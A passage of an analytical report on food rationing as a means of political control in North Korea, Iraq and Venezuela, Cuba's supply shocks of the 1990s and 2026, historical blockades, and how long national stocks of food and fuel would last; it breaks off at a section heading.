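Haggard and Noland found no evidence that North Korea's government deliberately starved any part of the general population, though they suspect it starved political prisoners. The collapse also hurt the government's supporters. Many of the roughly 4 million people with some protection, including soldiers and residents of Pyongyang, probably went hungry at some point.

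The evidence of what people thought of their rulers afterwards is clearer for North Korea than for the Soviet Union. *Political Attitudes under Repression* (Haggard and Noland, 2010) reports a November 2008 survey of 300 North Korean refugees living in South Korea. Nearly 87 per cent disagreed that Kim Jong-il's government was improving, and only one of the 300 had wanted to keep it. Yet fewer than 45 per cent in any group said people they knew joked about the government, and fewer than 40 per cent said people complained. Among those who had left most recently, 8 per cent said people spoke freely about Kim, and about the same share said people were organising against the government.

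People who risk their lives to leave a country probably like its government less than those who stay. Haggard and Noland adjusted for differences such as region and occupation, and estimated that average approval in the whole population would still be below 30 on a scale of 0 to 100. This adjustment cannot correct for whatever made these people leave when similar neighbours stayed. The refugees' accounts of silence are more convincing than the approval figure, because people who hate a government have little reason to understate the opposition to it.

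### Iraq's ration under sanctions

Saddam Hussein's government began rationing food almost as soon as the United Nations imposed sanctions on Iraq in August 1990, after the invasion of Kuwait. By early 2003 one family paid 60 cents a month for 180 pounds of flour, rice, sugar, oil, beans, chickpeas and tea, plus 16 bars of soap, according to The Seattle Times' *Food for thought* (2003). *Household Food Security in Iraq* puts the ration at 2,230 calories per person a day for 24 million people, more than twice what many Germans officially received in 1917. Iraq could provide this much partly because the UN had let it sell oil to buy food since the mid-1990s.

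American policymakers had expected sanctions to turn Iraqis against Saddam, but MERIP (2003), a research group on the Middle East, argued that rations seemed to make them more reliant on his government. By 2003 the World Food Programme estimated that 60 per cent of Iraqis depended on the oil-for-food programme for all their food, according to openDemocracy.

Rationing also helped the government keep track of people. Iraqis had to register again whenever they moved, a UN official told the Herald-Standard. Public councils that organised food, electricity and water also dealt with security. Eleanor Coghill wrote, in her introduction to a 1998 newspaper report on Iraq, that depending on the government for food had added the fear of starvation to the other fears that kept people in line.

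However, Iraq's ration was far less selective than North Korea's. People across the country paid the same low price for the same goods, as households do with Cuba's ration book. The Center for Economic and Social Rights' *Sanctions Against Iraq* described the system as efficient and fair, and credited it with preventing mass starvation. The ration was politically useful to Saddam mostly because families could be excluded from it, and a family without a card had almost no other way to get food.

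Dependence on the ration did not make Iraqis loyal. Stanford News (2018) reported that the political scientist Lisa Blaydes found more than 2,000 reports of rumours in the files of Saddam's Ba'ath Party, and that many of the rumours were hostile to the government or called for collective action. In the mid-1990s so many soldiers deserted that Saddam ordered doctors to cut off an ear of each deserter, and officials complained that the doctors were not doing it often enough.

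### Venezuela's food boxes and identity card

Venezuela's income per person fell by 73.8 per cent between 2012 and 2020. *Social Policy in Venezuela’s Bolivarian Revolution* (2026) traces how welfare programmes open to everyone during the oil boom became handouts that increasingly depended on politics. The best known were the subsidised food boxes that President Nicolás Maduro's government sold through local committees, known by the Spanish initials CLAP. People used an electronic "Fatherland Card" to get the boxes and other benefits.

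For the regional elections of October 2017, Venezuela's government set up "Red Points" beside polling stations, where people could renew the card. *Food, Technology, and Authoritarianism in Venezuela's Elections* (Penfold, 2018) reports that some voters said they had to leave their cards there while they voted. Staff could see who had not turned up and contact them. They could not see how anyone had voted, but people who had just handed over their cards may not have been sure of that.

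The governing party won 18 of 23 states with 54 per cent of the vote, although polls had shown strong support for the opposition. In a telephone survey of 1,200 people that month, 31 per cent of opposition supporters said they held the card and had voted for the government. Penfold also gives this figure as a share of only those opposition supporters who had the card. If the answers are honest, this is a clear case of compliance without loyalty. Either way, more than two-thirds of the group did not do what the government wanted.

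Other figures suggest a smaller effect. Among people registered for the food boxes, 63 per cent voted, just above the official national turnout of 61 per cent. Of those who voted, 60 per cent supported the government, but poorer Venezuelans had tended to support it before the card existed. Penfold acknowledges that ballot-stuffing and a demoralised opposition may also have contributed to the result. The survey team worked for the opposition, which had an interest in blaming its defeat on coercion.

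It is also hard to tell whether food wins support or mainly goes to people who already support the government. In a survey reported in CSIS's *The Maduro Diet*, 83 per cent of pro-Maduro voters said government food boxes were their main source of food, compared with 14 per cent of independents. Supporters may have received boxes first, and hungry people may have thought it wise to call themselves supporters. Susan Stokes and colleagues found in 2013 that government sympathisers in Venezuela, as in Argentina, India and Mexico, were much more likely to receive government gifts.

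An unexpected rerun of the governor's election in the state of Barinas in January 2022 allowed a cleaner test of how an election affects who gets the boxes. *How Clientelism Works* (2023) compares people in Barinas with voters in another part of the country and finds that the election made people in Barinas more likely to receive food packages. The government still lost, even though Barinas was Hugo Chávez's home state and his family had governed it for more than 20 years.

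In the presidential election of July 2024, the authorities declared Maduro the winner. The opposition published tally sheets from more than 80 per cent of the voting machines, which showed its candidate with about twice as many votes as Maduro. Protests spread through poor districts that had once supported the government, and the security forces arrested about 2,000 people. By then many people who depended on the state for food were evidently willing to vote against the government, and some were willing to protest.

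### Do rations work without police?

All four governments had secret police, prisons and informers as well as rations, so the food may have added little. North Korea is good evidence for this, because it stopped feeding most of its citizens in the 1990s without facing a serious revolt. In a South Korean government survey, more than 72 per cent of the refugees who arrived between 2016 and 2020 said they had never received rations, according to Deccan Herald's *North Korea defectors cite dwindling food rations, market reliance* (2024). The government could still arrest them for a careless remark while they lived there. Haggard and Noland conclude that repression appears to work there, despite widespread cynicism.

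Iraq shows that rations do little to secure obedience without police to back them up. In March 1991, just after the army lost the war in Kuwait, revolts broke out in most of Iraq's provinces, although the government had been rationing food for about six months. The army crushed the revolts in the south but soon lost control of much of the Kurdish north. That October, Baghdad withdrew its officials from the north and cut off most of the rations and fuel it sent there. The Kurds did not submit, and in May 1992 they elected their own parliament. But they had foreign aid, Western air protection and a long history of fighting Baghdad, so a more isolated population might have submitted.

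But governments also used rations to control behaviour that is difficult to police. They could make people register an address, stay in a job and turn up at a polling station without sending an officer to every door. On this evidence, rations did more than police to shape everyday conduct but less to prevent revolts.

Police also help rations work as a means of control by keeping people from getting food elsewhere. Around January 2023, North Korea banned markets from selling rice and maize and made people buy them from state grain stores. Officials also crack down on farmers who privately sell 15 kilograms or more, according to Ishimaru (2026), a journalist with contacts inside the country. Without that enforcement, people could buy from the farmers instead.

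### When the rations stop

People may first respond to a ration cut with open protest, especially if they still have the strength and know whom to blame. In April 1932 officials reduced rations in the textile towns of the Ivanovo region, north-east of Moscow, and thousands of workers went on strike. The government arrested the leaders but also sent food.

North Koreans in the 1990s had much less freedom to protest, and they mostly coped by disobeying rules. They foraged, traded, travelled without permission and crossed into China. Farmers had received very low rations after the harvests of 1995 and 1996 and had good reason to hide grain, which left less for the cities. The government opened small detention centres to punish people for moving around, but it also raised farmers' rations in 1999 and legalised the markets in 2003. It had lost much of its control over how people fed themselves,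 but it stayed in power.

The markets may also have led people to speak more freely about the government. In the 2008 survey, refugees whose households had earned a larger share of their income from trade were more likely to say that people joked about the government. This could be because traders hear more news and depend less on officials, but people who already disliked the government may also have been quicker to start trading.

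Venezuela's food boxes became less reliable but did not stop. A Venezuelan campaign group counted 11 million deliveries in February 2019 and only 2.5 million that November, according to *Social Control*, an article in the US military magazine Diálogo Américas, which had reason to stress the failure. Caracas Chronicles' *Freedom of Choice Starts at the Stomach* (2021) reports that barely 38 per cent of households received a box every month in 2020. A threat to withhold a box is weak if the box may not come anyway. Even in 2017, when deliveries mattered more, one woman's son ignored a text message telling him to vote, saying "I'm not supporting those thieves", according to Caracas Chronicles' *It's Ocariz or my CLAP* (2017).

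North Korea's new grain stores are an attempt to recover the control over food that the state lost. They sell twice a month through neighbourhood units, and by 2021 workers who reported regularly for duty could get a few extra days' maize. ASIAPRESS (2026), the news agency Ishimaru writes for, says the aim is to make money and to control people through their supply of calories. Supplies have become steadier, but the stores now charge close to market prices, and people Daily NK (2026) interviewed were frustrated by the cost and the uneven quality. The state used to give people grain almost free in return for obedience. Now it expects them to pay as well, and Ishimaru reports that many cannot afford what is on sale.

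## How do people adapt when supplies are suddenly cut?

Like North Korea, Cuba lost its Soviet aid around 1990, but its government went on sharing out the available food, and people went hungry without a mass famine. In January 2026 the United States cut off most of Cuba's imported oil, so the country has now had two sudden losses of supply about 35 years apart under the same ruling party. The collapsing Soviet Union demanded nothing in return for its oil, whereas the United States wants political change.

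### Cuba's Special Period

Before 1990, about four-fifths of Cuba's foreign trade was with the Soviet Union and its allies, which paid high prices for Cuban sugar and sold Cuba cheap oil. Between 1989 and 1993 Cuba's imports fell by about three-quarters, its oil supply roughly halved and its economy shrank by about a third. Fidel Castro's government called the crisis the Special Period in Time of Peace, borrowing the name from its plans for life under a wartime blockade.

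Manuel Franco and colleagues estimated in a 2007 paper in the *American Journal of Epidemiology* that the crisis cut the average Cuban's food intake from 2,899 to 1,863 calories a day. That was more than the Minnesota volunteers ate, but many Cubans were also doing much more physical work than before.

With little fuel for buses, the Cuban government imported more than a million bicycles from China. Farmers who could not run their tractors trained oxen, and the number of working animals at least doubled. In the cities, people planted vegetables on vacant lots, often in raised beds of compost because the ground was poor or paved. The state gave them the land and sent advisers. In 1993 it turned most of its huge farms into cooperatives, and a year later it let farmers sell their surplus at market prices.

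City gardens supplied many of Havana's fresh vegetables, but admirers sometimes overstate their role by crediting them with feeding the island. Vegetables contain few calories, and Cuba still had to import much of its grain.

The poorer diet caused an epidemic of nerve disease. Between 1991 and 1993 more than 50,000 people developed blurred vision, numb limbs or both. Researchers linked the illness mainly to a lack of B vitamins, made worse by smoking. Cases fell sharply after the government gave vitamin tablets to the whole population in 1993.

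Surprisingly, some measures of health improved. Franco and colleagues found that the share of Cuban adults who were physically active rose from 30 to 67 per cent, while obesity fell from 14 to 7 per cent. Between 1997 and 2002, deaths from diabetes fell by 51 per cent and deaths from coronary heart disease by 35 per cent. In a 2013 study in the *BMJ*, the team estimated that Cubans had lost 5.5 kilograms on average and later regained it, and that deaths from diabetes rose by 49 per cent between 2002 and 2010. Both studies compare national trends rather than following individuals, so they cannot rule out other causes, such as changes in smoking. Death rates among old people rose modestly during the crisis.

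On 5 August 1994, after people hijacked several ferries to reach Florida, thousands gathered on Havana's seafront, and some threw stones and broke shop windows. Police and government supporters ended the protest within hours. Castro then ordered the coastguard to stop turning back people leaving by sea, and about 35,000 set off for the United States on rafts and small boats. In September the American government agreed to admit at least 20,000 Cubans a year, and Cuba agreed to stop the departures. Opening the coast let many discontented people leave and gave Castro something to bargain with.

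Cuba's government made economic concessions during the crisis but kept one-party rule, even though the United States tightened its trade embargo in 1992 and 1996. The economy began to recover in 1994, helped by tourists, foreign investors and money from relatives abroad. From 2000, Venezuela replaced much of the lost oil, which left Cuba dependent on another political ally.

### The oil blockade of 2026

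At the start of 2026, Venezuela and Mexico were supplying about 75 per cent of Cuba's imported oil, according to Blum's *Cuba is quickly nearing a point of no return* (2026). On 3 January, American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and the Venezuelan shipments stopped. On 29 January, President Trump signed Executive Order 14380, *Addressing Threats to the United States by the Government of Cuba* (Federal Register, 2026). It declared a national emergency and allowed him to put an extra tariff on goods from any country that supplied oil to Cuba, directly or indirectly. Mexico then stopped its shipments too.

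The tariff threat lasted three weeks. On 20 February the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law Trump had used did not authorise tariffs, and he withdrew them but kept the national emergency, according to the Leadership Now Project. Mexico's president, Claudia Sheinbaum, said the threat was gone and her government was considering new shipments, according to Belly of the Beast's *SCOTUS Tariff Decision Could Puncture Trump's Oil Blockade*. But Mexican oil did not return. MarineLink's *US Fuel Exports to Cuba Spur Chaotic Black Market* (2026) reports that US Coast Guard ships were patrolling the waters off Cuba, and that sanctions and threats kept many tankers from setting out. In May, Trump extended the sanctions to foreigners who do business with Cuba.

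The American demand was much vaguer than the means of enforcing it. In the order, Trump accused Cuba of hosting a Russian intelligence base, supporting terrorism and persecuting its own people. He wrote that he might modify the measures if Cuba took "significant steps" and aligned "sufficiently" with American foreign policy, without promising to lift them. In February he urged Cuba to make a deal but did not say what he wanted. Schelling saw the same difficulty in ordering someone to go back without saying how far.

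### How much fuel got through

Democracy Now! (2026) reported that one Russian tanker reached the port of Matanzas at the end of March with about 700,000 barrels of crude oil. It was the only tanker from another country to arrive between January and November, according to *El grifo de Rubio* ("Rubio's tap"), an opinion column that draws on a Wall Street Journal analysis.

Most of the other imported fuel came from the United States itself. In February Washington began allowing American companies to sell fuel to private Cuban businesses and individuals, but not to the Cuban state. The Rio Times' *US Fuel Sales to Cuba Fall 39% in September* (2026) puts US sales at 2.762 million barrels from January to September. Cuba also produces about 27,000 barrels of oil a day but needs about 100,000, according to UA.News.

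The table uses these figures to estimate how much of its normal need Cuba could meet in the first nine months of 2026.

| Source | Barrels a day, averaged over 273 days | Share of need |
|---|---|---|
| Cuban wells | 27,000 | 27 per cent |
| American sales to private buyers | 10,100 | 10 per cent |
| Russian tanker | 2,600 | 3 per cent |
| Total | 39,700 | 40 per cent |

The estimate leaves out stocks and smuggled fuel. The American share is also uncertain, because the Wall Street Journal counted only 1.6 million barrels up to August, which would lower the share to about 7 per cent.

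Selling fuel only to private buyers in Cuba was a form of selective supply. Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, wanted to give private firms an advantage over the state, and the policy has partly worked. The Cuban government let small firms import fuel, licensed almost 200 businesses to sell it wholesale and began renting out its own petrol stations, ending its six-decade monopoly. But some of the fuel went to the state anyway. Documents from CIMEX, a state trading company, show that at least 16 of its 21 fuel suppliers were private firms. In October the American authorities said they had seized 90 cargoes bound for another state company, totalling 600,000 gallons, enough to meet the country's needs for about three and a half hours.

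The fuel mainly helped people who could pay for it. In the spring, a litre of petrol on the black market cost up to $10, about as much as an average state employee earned in a month. Restaurants, taxis and generator owners could keep operating while buses and hospitals ran short of fuel.

### Blackouts, illness and blame

Cuba's energy minister, Vicente de la O Levy, announced on 14 May that the country's reserves of fuel oil and diesel had run out. Many districts of Havana had no electricity for 20 hours a day, according to *Cuba's power grid 'critical' as US blocks fuel shipments* (Rahn, 2026). The national grid collapsed three times in March, and La Notizia's *Embargo a Cuba, per la prima volta in 34 anni* (2026) reports eight complete collapses by late November.

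In Cuba, unpredictable power cuts were harder to live with than planned ones. *Trump's blockade of Cuba has created an upside-down world* (Rodriguez, 2026) explains that the government used to schedule most blackouts, which usually lasted two or three hours. By August an outage could last 30 hours or more, and one woman in Havana got up at 3 a.m. to cook beans when the lights came on. Families bought small generators and rechargeable fans, cooked over wood fires, and filled plastic bottles whenever the water pumps had power. Some received solar panels from relatives abroad.

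The best-known health figures are from before the blockade, so they can show only how vulnerable Cubans already were. The Straits Times' *WHO chief urges US to lift sanctions on Cuba* reports that life expectancy fell from 78.8 years in 2020 to 74.4 in 2025, while infant deaths rose from about 4 to 9.9 per 1,000 births. NDTV's *Life Expectancy Falls In Cuba For The First Time Since 1950* reports that survival from childhood cancer has dropped from 85 to 65 per cent since January. Doctors usually measure cancer survival over several years, so it is hard to know what a change within ten months means. La Notizia reports a backlog of 98,500 patients waiting for surgery, including 12,000 children, but does not give the number from before the blockade.

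President Miguel Díaz-Canel of Cuba blames the crisis on a "genocidal energy blockade", while Rubio blames a broken economy and corruption in the Cuban military. In October the American ambassador to the United Nations, Mike Waltz, denied that there was a blockade, although Trump had said in February that "there's an embargo" and "there's no oil".

Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, the head of the World Health Organization, blamed both the sanctions and Cuba's "internal problems". The Council on Foreign Relations (2026), an American research institute, also traces the crisis to both long-standing weaknesses and policy decisions. Blackouts had been getting worse for five years, so the blockade cannot be the only cause. But Díaz-Canel said in August that power stations with a capacity of 1,400 megawatts were idle for lack of fuel. A country with 40 per cent of its usual oil would have serious shortages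 under any economic system.

### What the pressure has obtained

Díaz-Canel acknowledged talks with Washington in March. Around the same time, Cuba announced the release of 51 prisoners but did not make clear how many were political prisoners, according to Fakti.bg (2026). Rubio said Cuba's changes were not "dramatic" enough and that the country needed new leaders. In May, the CIA director visited Havana, and the United States offered $100 million in aid for the Catholic Church and other independent groups to distribute. The talks stalled when the United States asked for Díaz-Canel to leave office.

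The Cuban government has since gone much further on the economy. According to The Rio Times' *Cuba Leader Says People Want Fewer Blackouts* (2026), it has announced 176 reforms. It has also opened whole sectors to private owners and foreign investors, but it refuses to discuss its political system. According to Ramirez's *Cuban Regime Admits to Accepting U.S. Communication Channel* (2026), Cuba's deputy foreign minister, Carlos Fernández de Cossío, blamed American conditions for the failure of the talks.

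Protests in Cuba have been small. In May hundreds of people in Havana's outskirts banged pots, burned rubbish in the roads and shouted "Turn on the lights!" Further neighbourhood protests followed blackouts of more than 48 hours, but none was nearly as large as the nationwide protests of July 2021, according to Entrevue (2026), a French magazine. The police have increased their surveillance.

On 4 December Trump said that Cuban officials were calling all the time and wanted a deal. Neither government had confirmed one, and the blockade was in its eleventh month. American officials were still looking for someone inside the Cuban leadership who would work with them, according to a Spanish newspaper report relayed by La Nouvelle Tribune (2026). The report also described American plans for an airborne assault, though Trump had not ordered one.

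Cuba's leaders have little reason to trust an American offer. They released prisoners and opened the fuel trade, but the blockade wasn't lifted. They would also risk prosecution or capture if they gave up power, because American prosecutors indicted the former president Raúl Castro in May and American soldiers had already seized Maduro. In the household calculation, *V* is very high for them, while other people suffer most of the hardship.

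### Getting past a blockade

Very few ship operators have been willing to challenge the blockade of Cuba. Three earlier cases differ in how much of the supplies got through and what people used them for.

During the American Civil War, fast steamers slipped through the Union blockade to carry goods between the Confederacy and neutral ports such as Nassau and Bermuda. The historian Stephen Wise estimated in *Lifeline of the Confederacy* (1988) that about 1,000 of 1,300 attempts by steamers succeeded, and that they brought in 60 per cent of the South's modern weapons. But the South exported only about half a million bales of cotton in the last three years of the war, compared with about ten million in the three years before it. The blockade was only part of the reason. Planters had also held back cotton in 1861, hoping to force Britain to help them, and later planted less. Steamers small and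 fast enough to escape warships could carry rifles for an army but not the trade of a whole economy. Captains also made good money from luxuries, and in 1864 the Confederate government banned many luxury imports and claimed half the space on the ships.

In June 1948 the Soviet Union closed the roads, railways and canals to West Berlin, where more than two million people lived, mainly because it objected to a new western currency and plans for a West German state. American and British planners thought the city needed at least 4,500 tons of supplies a day, far less than the roughly 12,000 it had received before. Aircraft delivered only about 2,200 tons a day in July, but about 7,800 by April 1949. Around two-thirds of the cargo was coal. Historians have since found that West Berliners also got a good deal of food and fuel from the surrounding Soviet zone. The Soviet Union lifted the blockade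 in May 1949 without getting what it wanted, but it had never tried to shoot the aircraft down.

The people of besieged Sarajevo had an airlift and, from mid-1993, a tunnel about 800 metres long under the airport runway. The tunnel plausibly carried about 30 tons a day. Some popular accounts claim that 20 million tons of food passed through it, but that would be more than 20,000 tons a day, or about 60 kilograms for each resident, through a passage where most adults had to stoop.

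| Route | Carried | Need | Share of need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confederate cotton exports | 0.5 million bales in three years | 10 million bales in three pre-war years | 5 per cent |
| Berlin airlift, July 1948 | 2,200 tons a day | 4,500 tons a day | 49 per cent |
| Berlin airlift, April 1949 | 7,800 tons a day | 4,500 tons a day | 173 per cent |
| Sarajevo airlift | 125 tons a day | 210 tons a day | 60 per cent |
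| Sarajevo tunnel | 30 tons a day | 210 tons a day | 14 per cent |

The figure for Sarajevo's food needs assumes 350,000 people each eating 600 grams of grain a day, or about 2,100 calories. The tunnel could not have fed the city even if it had carried only food. It was valuable mainly because the Bosnian army controlled it and could use it to bring in weapons and fuel that the United Nations would not fly in.

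### What adaptation requires

Cubans adapted in the 1990s partly because they had farmland, a warm climate and older farmers who still knew how to work with oxen. Few people in a besieged city have any of these. Even with these advantages, food supplies in Cuba took about five years to start recovering, and Cubans got through those years on imports and a ration system that still worked. In 2026 they had much less time, because the fuel reserves ran out after four months. The ration book had also stopped supplying food regularly by November, according to Entrevue.

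Skills and local resources can replace some goods much more easily than others. Commuters can switch to bicycles, but water pumps and hospitals still need power. According to *U.S. Oil Blockade Could Condemn Cubans to Die Without a Deal* (Schlenker, 2026), an essay that opposes the blockade, Cuban engineers have been building solar parks quickly and have become faster at restarting the grid. They still need imported panels and spare parts, just as Ukraine needs imported fuel for its generators. In North Korea, traders kept many people alive after state rations stopped, but they too relied on goods from China.

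Emigration helps those who leave, and the money and equipment they send home help those who stay. But emigration can also make a shortage harder to survive, because many who leave are young or skilled. Schlenker writes that about 20 per cent of Cuba's population has left over the past several years. The United States has now stopped issuing most visas to Cubans, which makes it harder for the Cuban government to ease discontent by letting people go, as it did in 1994. Mass departures could still put pressure on the US government, however, because prominent Republicans fear a new migration crisis off Florida.

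## How long could a modern society last without food and fuel deliveries?

Cuba's fuel reserves ran out about four months after the United States cut off its oil in 2026, even though Cubans had decades of practice at living with shortages. Richer countries often store less, because storage is expensive and regular deliveries make it seem unnecessary. No rich country has recently lost all its food and fuel deliveries, so estimates have to rely on published figures on stocks and on what people did in shorter disruptions.

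### What homes and shops hold

British supermarkets depend on continuous restocking and keep little or no stock on site, according to *Resilience of the food supply chain to disruptions* (2026), a report by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog. Manufacturers and refrigerated warehouses hold a little more. Shops kept enough food on sale through the COVID-19 pandemic, the war in Ukraine and cyber-attacks on retailers, because they could quickly switch suppliers. But most deliveries continued during those disruptions, and the auditors note that Britain has not yet faced an event that made its food supply fail.

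In a 2025 government survey, 66 per cent of people in Britain said they had enough no-cook food to last their household about three days. In October 2026 the government advised everyone to keep three days' supplies at home, according to The Straits Times' *UK makes quiet shift to prepare for supply chain shortages* (2026). In a YouGov poll of more than 1,000 parents, 29 per cent said they would find this difficult, rising to 45 per cent among those with household incomes below £25,000, according to LBC's *Many families to find it difficult to stockpile for emergencies, poll finds*.

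Shops carry so little stock that households taking sensible precautions can empty them. If the other 34 per cent of households each bought three days' food on the same morning, they would buy about as much extra food as the whole country eats in a day (0.34 × 3 ≈ 1). Shelves can therefore go bare before anyone is hungry, as some did early in the pandemic.

### Why electricity matters most

A power failure can put food, water and fuel out of reach even when there is plenty of each. About half the food eaten in Britain passes through refrigerated stores and vehicles. Petrol stations need electricity to pump fuel, shops need it to take card payments, and most water systems need it to run their pumps. The Canton of Geneva's *Emergency provisions and national economic supplies* advises Swiss households to keep a week's food, nine litres of water per person, and some small banknotes in case card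 payments stop working. Stored grain is also not much use without power to mill it. Sweden is testing mobile generators for its food industry and considering mobile mills.

In 2011 Thomas Petermann and colleagues studied for the German parliament what would happen if several German states lost power for at least two weeks. Most mobile phones and petrol stations would stop working within hours. Hospitals would run at a reduced level on generators, which German rules require to have fuel for at least 24 hours. Water towers commonly hold about a day's supply, so taps would run dry soon after that, except where water flows downhill from its source. Shops would sell out within days. Petermann and colleagues expected health care to collapse across the area by the end of the first week, even with outside help.

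Spain and Portugal experienced the first day of this scenario on 28 April 2025, when both countries lost all power on their mainland grids in about 90 seconds. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, attributes the blackout to many interacting technical problems. It affected about 60 million people, according to heise online's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal followed unusual fluctuations*. Digital Substation, a trade publication, reports that full service took 12 hours to return in Portugal and 16 in Spain. Power lines from France and Morocco helped to restart the Spanish grid, and electricity returned in both countries before hospitals ran out of fuel or households ran out of food.

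An outage lasts much longer if it damages equipment. From the end of 2026, Britain's grid operator must be able to restore 60 per cent of demand within 24 hours and all of it within five days. Households are supposed to keep only three days' supplies. A national exercise in 2023 found many of the government's plans for such an outage inadequate. One recommendation was a detailed emergency plan for food, but the food ministry judged the cost disproportionate to the risk and is preparing a more basic plan.

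### The shortest stock sets the limit

Suppose an isolated town has enough grain for 30 days at normal use. On half rations the grain lasts 60 days. In general, a stock of *S* days lasts *S* / *r* days if people use a fraction *r* of the normal amount.

The town also uses diesel to pump its water. It has enough for 10 days at the full rate and cannot reduce pumping below 70 per cent without leaving some districts dry, so the diesel lasts at most 10 / 0.7, or about 14 days. The town would then have 46 days' grain left but no running water. Doubling the grain store would not keep the water running, but another four days' diesel at the full rate would add nearly six days.

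Deliveries can matter even more than rationing. If a town has enough stock for *S* days of normal use, rations itself to a fraction *r* of normal use and receives deliveries covering a fraction *d*, the stock lasts *S* / (*r* − *d*) days. With half rations and deliveries of 40 per cent of normal use, 30 days of grain would last 300 days. With deliveries of 50 per cent, it would never run out. This is why the airlift to Sarajevo and the smuggling into Daraya mattered so much, although neither provided a normal diet.

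These calculations assume that everyone shares food equally and that people on half rations can function normally. The Minnesota volunteers could not, so a town that had to dig its own fields or clear its own roads would struggle to do this work even while it still had grain.

### Countries that store and countries that buy

The table compares national reserves. The figures for Taiwan come from CSIS's *The Iran Conflict Illuminates Taiwan’s Unique Energy Security Challenge*, those for Vietnam and Indonesia from bne IntelliNews' *Asia’s energy reserves under pressure as ‘2026 energy shock’ takes hold* (2026), and the Swiss figure from Swissinfo. Finland's grain figure comes from the National Audit Office and its fuel figure from the National Emergency Supply Agency's *Topical questions and answers about security of supply*. The British entry comes from a minister's written answer of April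 2026, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Food Supply* (2026).

| Country | Reserve | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | National food stockpile | None, and no plans for one |
| Taiwan | Natural gas | 12 days |
| Vietnam | Energy | About 15 days |
| Indonesia | Energy | About 20 days |
| Taiwan | Coal | 40 days |
| Taiwan | Crude oil | 140 days |
| Switzerland | Food | 3 to 4 months without any food imports |
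| Finland | Imported fuels | 5 months |
| Finland | Grain | About 9 months |

Switzerland grows only about half of its food. The government decides which goods the country must stock and how much of each, but the stocks belong to private companies, of which there were about 280 at the end of 2025, according to the Federal Office for National Economic Supply's *Strategic stockpiling*. The companies regularly sell and replace the goods to keep them fresh, and the government guarantees the loans that pay for them.

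According to SwissCommunity, Switzerland's reserves during the Cold War were large enough for 12 months, but the government reduced them in the 1990s. It has since proposed building them up to last 12 months again, at a lower level of consumption. Cereal stocks would grow by 50 per cent but have to last at least three times as long, so people could use them at only about half the rate now planned.

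Reserves can fall short of their targets. During the oil shortage of 2026, Switzerland had 72 days' aviation fuel instead of the required 90, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss aviation fuel reserves below mandatory levels*. Finland's figure for fuel comes from a 2018 government decision, which a new decision replaced in October 2024. Its grain reserve, however, exceeds the six-month minimum that the National Emergency Supply Agency gave under the 2018 decision.

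Britain produces about 60 per cent of its food, measured by value. Without trade, it might not be able to feed 60 per cent of its people, because its farms need imported fertiliser and animal feed and some of its most valuable products contain few calories. Britain relies on buying from many countries, which works as long as ships keep arriving and other countries have food to sell.

### How Taiwan replaced a third of its gas

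Taiwan lost a major source of fuel in 2026. It imports about 96 per cent of its energy, and gas generates nearly half of its electricity. A third of that gas came from Qatar until the war between the United States, Israel and Iran disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz at the end of February. No Qatari gas reached Taiwan in April or May, according to S&P Global (2026).

CPC, the state company that imports Taiwan's gas, took over cargoes bound for Japan and South Korea, reportedly with those countries' agreement. Gas deliveries from the United States tripled, from 0.44 million tonnes in March to May 2025 to 1.33 million tonnes in the same months of 2026. By early May there had been no shortage of electricity or oil, according to a government statement in Bloomberg's *Taiwan Estimates It Has Enough Gas Supply Through September* (2026). Chuang (2026) reported in *Taiwan accelerates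 winter energy preparations as Middle East conflict raises supply risk* that supplies were still stable in late July.

*Crisis in the Strait of Hormuz* (Simorre, 2026) cites a government estimate that the emergency would make CPC pay about $6.5 billion extra for gas and oil by the middle of the year. The government let state companies bear the cost instead of raising electricity prices before November's local elections.

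A country that loses a supplier can buy from another, but money doesn't help if its sea routes are closed. Taiwan's Research Institute for Democracy, Society and Emerging Technology estimates that the island could last more than 40 days without any energy imports. A rough calculation suggests that it would have about 62 per cent of its normal electricity during those 40 days. Gas provided 48 per cent of Taiwan's electricity in 2025, coal 35 per cent and renewables 13 per cent. To make 12 days' gas last 40 days, power stations would have to burn it at 30 per cent of the usual rate, which would provide about 14 per cent of normal electricity. Coal and renewables, at their usual output, would supply the rest of the 62 per cent.

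After day 40, the gas and coal would be gone. Taiwan would still have 100 days' crude oil, but very few of its power stations can burn oil. This calculation ignores gas that factories and homes use directly, and assumes that no stock is lost and renewables keep working normally. The government would have to choose who went without electricity. TSMC, the company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, uses 9 per cent of the island's supply.

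### Nine meals from anarchy

Estimates like these show when stocks would run out, but not when order would break down, people would die or a government would give in. According to a popular saying, society is only nine meals from anarchy, which would mean that order would break down after three days.

The etymologist Barry Popik traced the saying that society is nine meals from anarchy to the *Denver Post* of 17 October 1896, which described "the last nine meals we've had" as the only barrier to anarchy. The journalist Alfred Henry Lewis repeated the idea in *Cosmopolitan* in 1906. Later versions changed the number of meals to three or seven and replaced anarchy with revolution. Some credited the Romans or Trotsky, but Popik's *Every nation is about nine meals away from a revolution* gives no example of either claim from before 2004. The British writer Andrew Simms titled his 2008 report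 on oil dependence *Nine Meals from Anarchy*.

Lewis and the *Denver Post* were stating an opinion without measurements behind it. A writer in *The Atlantic* remarked more perceptively in 1945 that people who miss nine meals and then get a bare subsistence diet become inert. The Minnesota experiment and the Warsaw ghetto study support this remark better than they support the original saying.

New York City's three famous blackouts show that disorder depends little on hunger. The city stayed largely calm in November 1965 and August 2003. In July 1977, looters broke into more than 1,600 shops and police arrested about 3,800 people, although the power was off for only about 25 hours. The looting started within hours, before anyone had missed more than a meal. The 1977 blackout came at night, during a heatwave, in a city with high unemployment and a police force weakened by budget cuts.

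During the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal, people directed traffic, gathered around battery-powered radios and walked home. Some shops ran out of bottled water, and many people without cash could not buy anything, but there was no wave of looting. This fits decades of research by the American sociologist Enrico Quarantelli and his colleagues, who found that panic is rare in disasters and that most people help their neighbours.

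Officials often expect more disorder than occurs. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, the press reported murders and rapes among the people sheltering in the Superdome stadium, but most of these reports were false or impossible to confirm. Looting did occur, but the fear of it also caused harm, because the mayor moved about 1,500 police officers from rescue work to stopping looters.

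Disaster research may still give too hopeful a picture of a long, deliberate shortage, because most disaster victims expect help within days. After an earthquake in Chile in February 2010, people in Concepción began emptying supermarkets within about a day, and the government sent thousands of troops to restore order. As Dirks found, communities also share more at the start of a famine than later.

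### Illness and death

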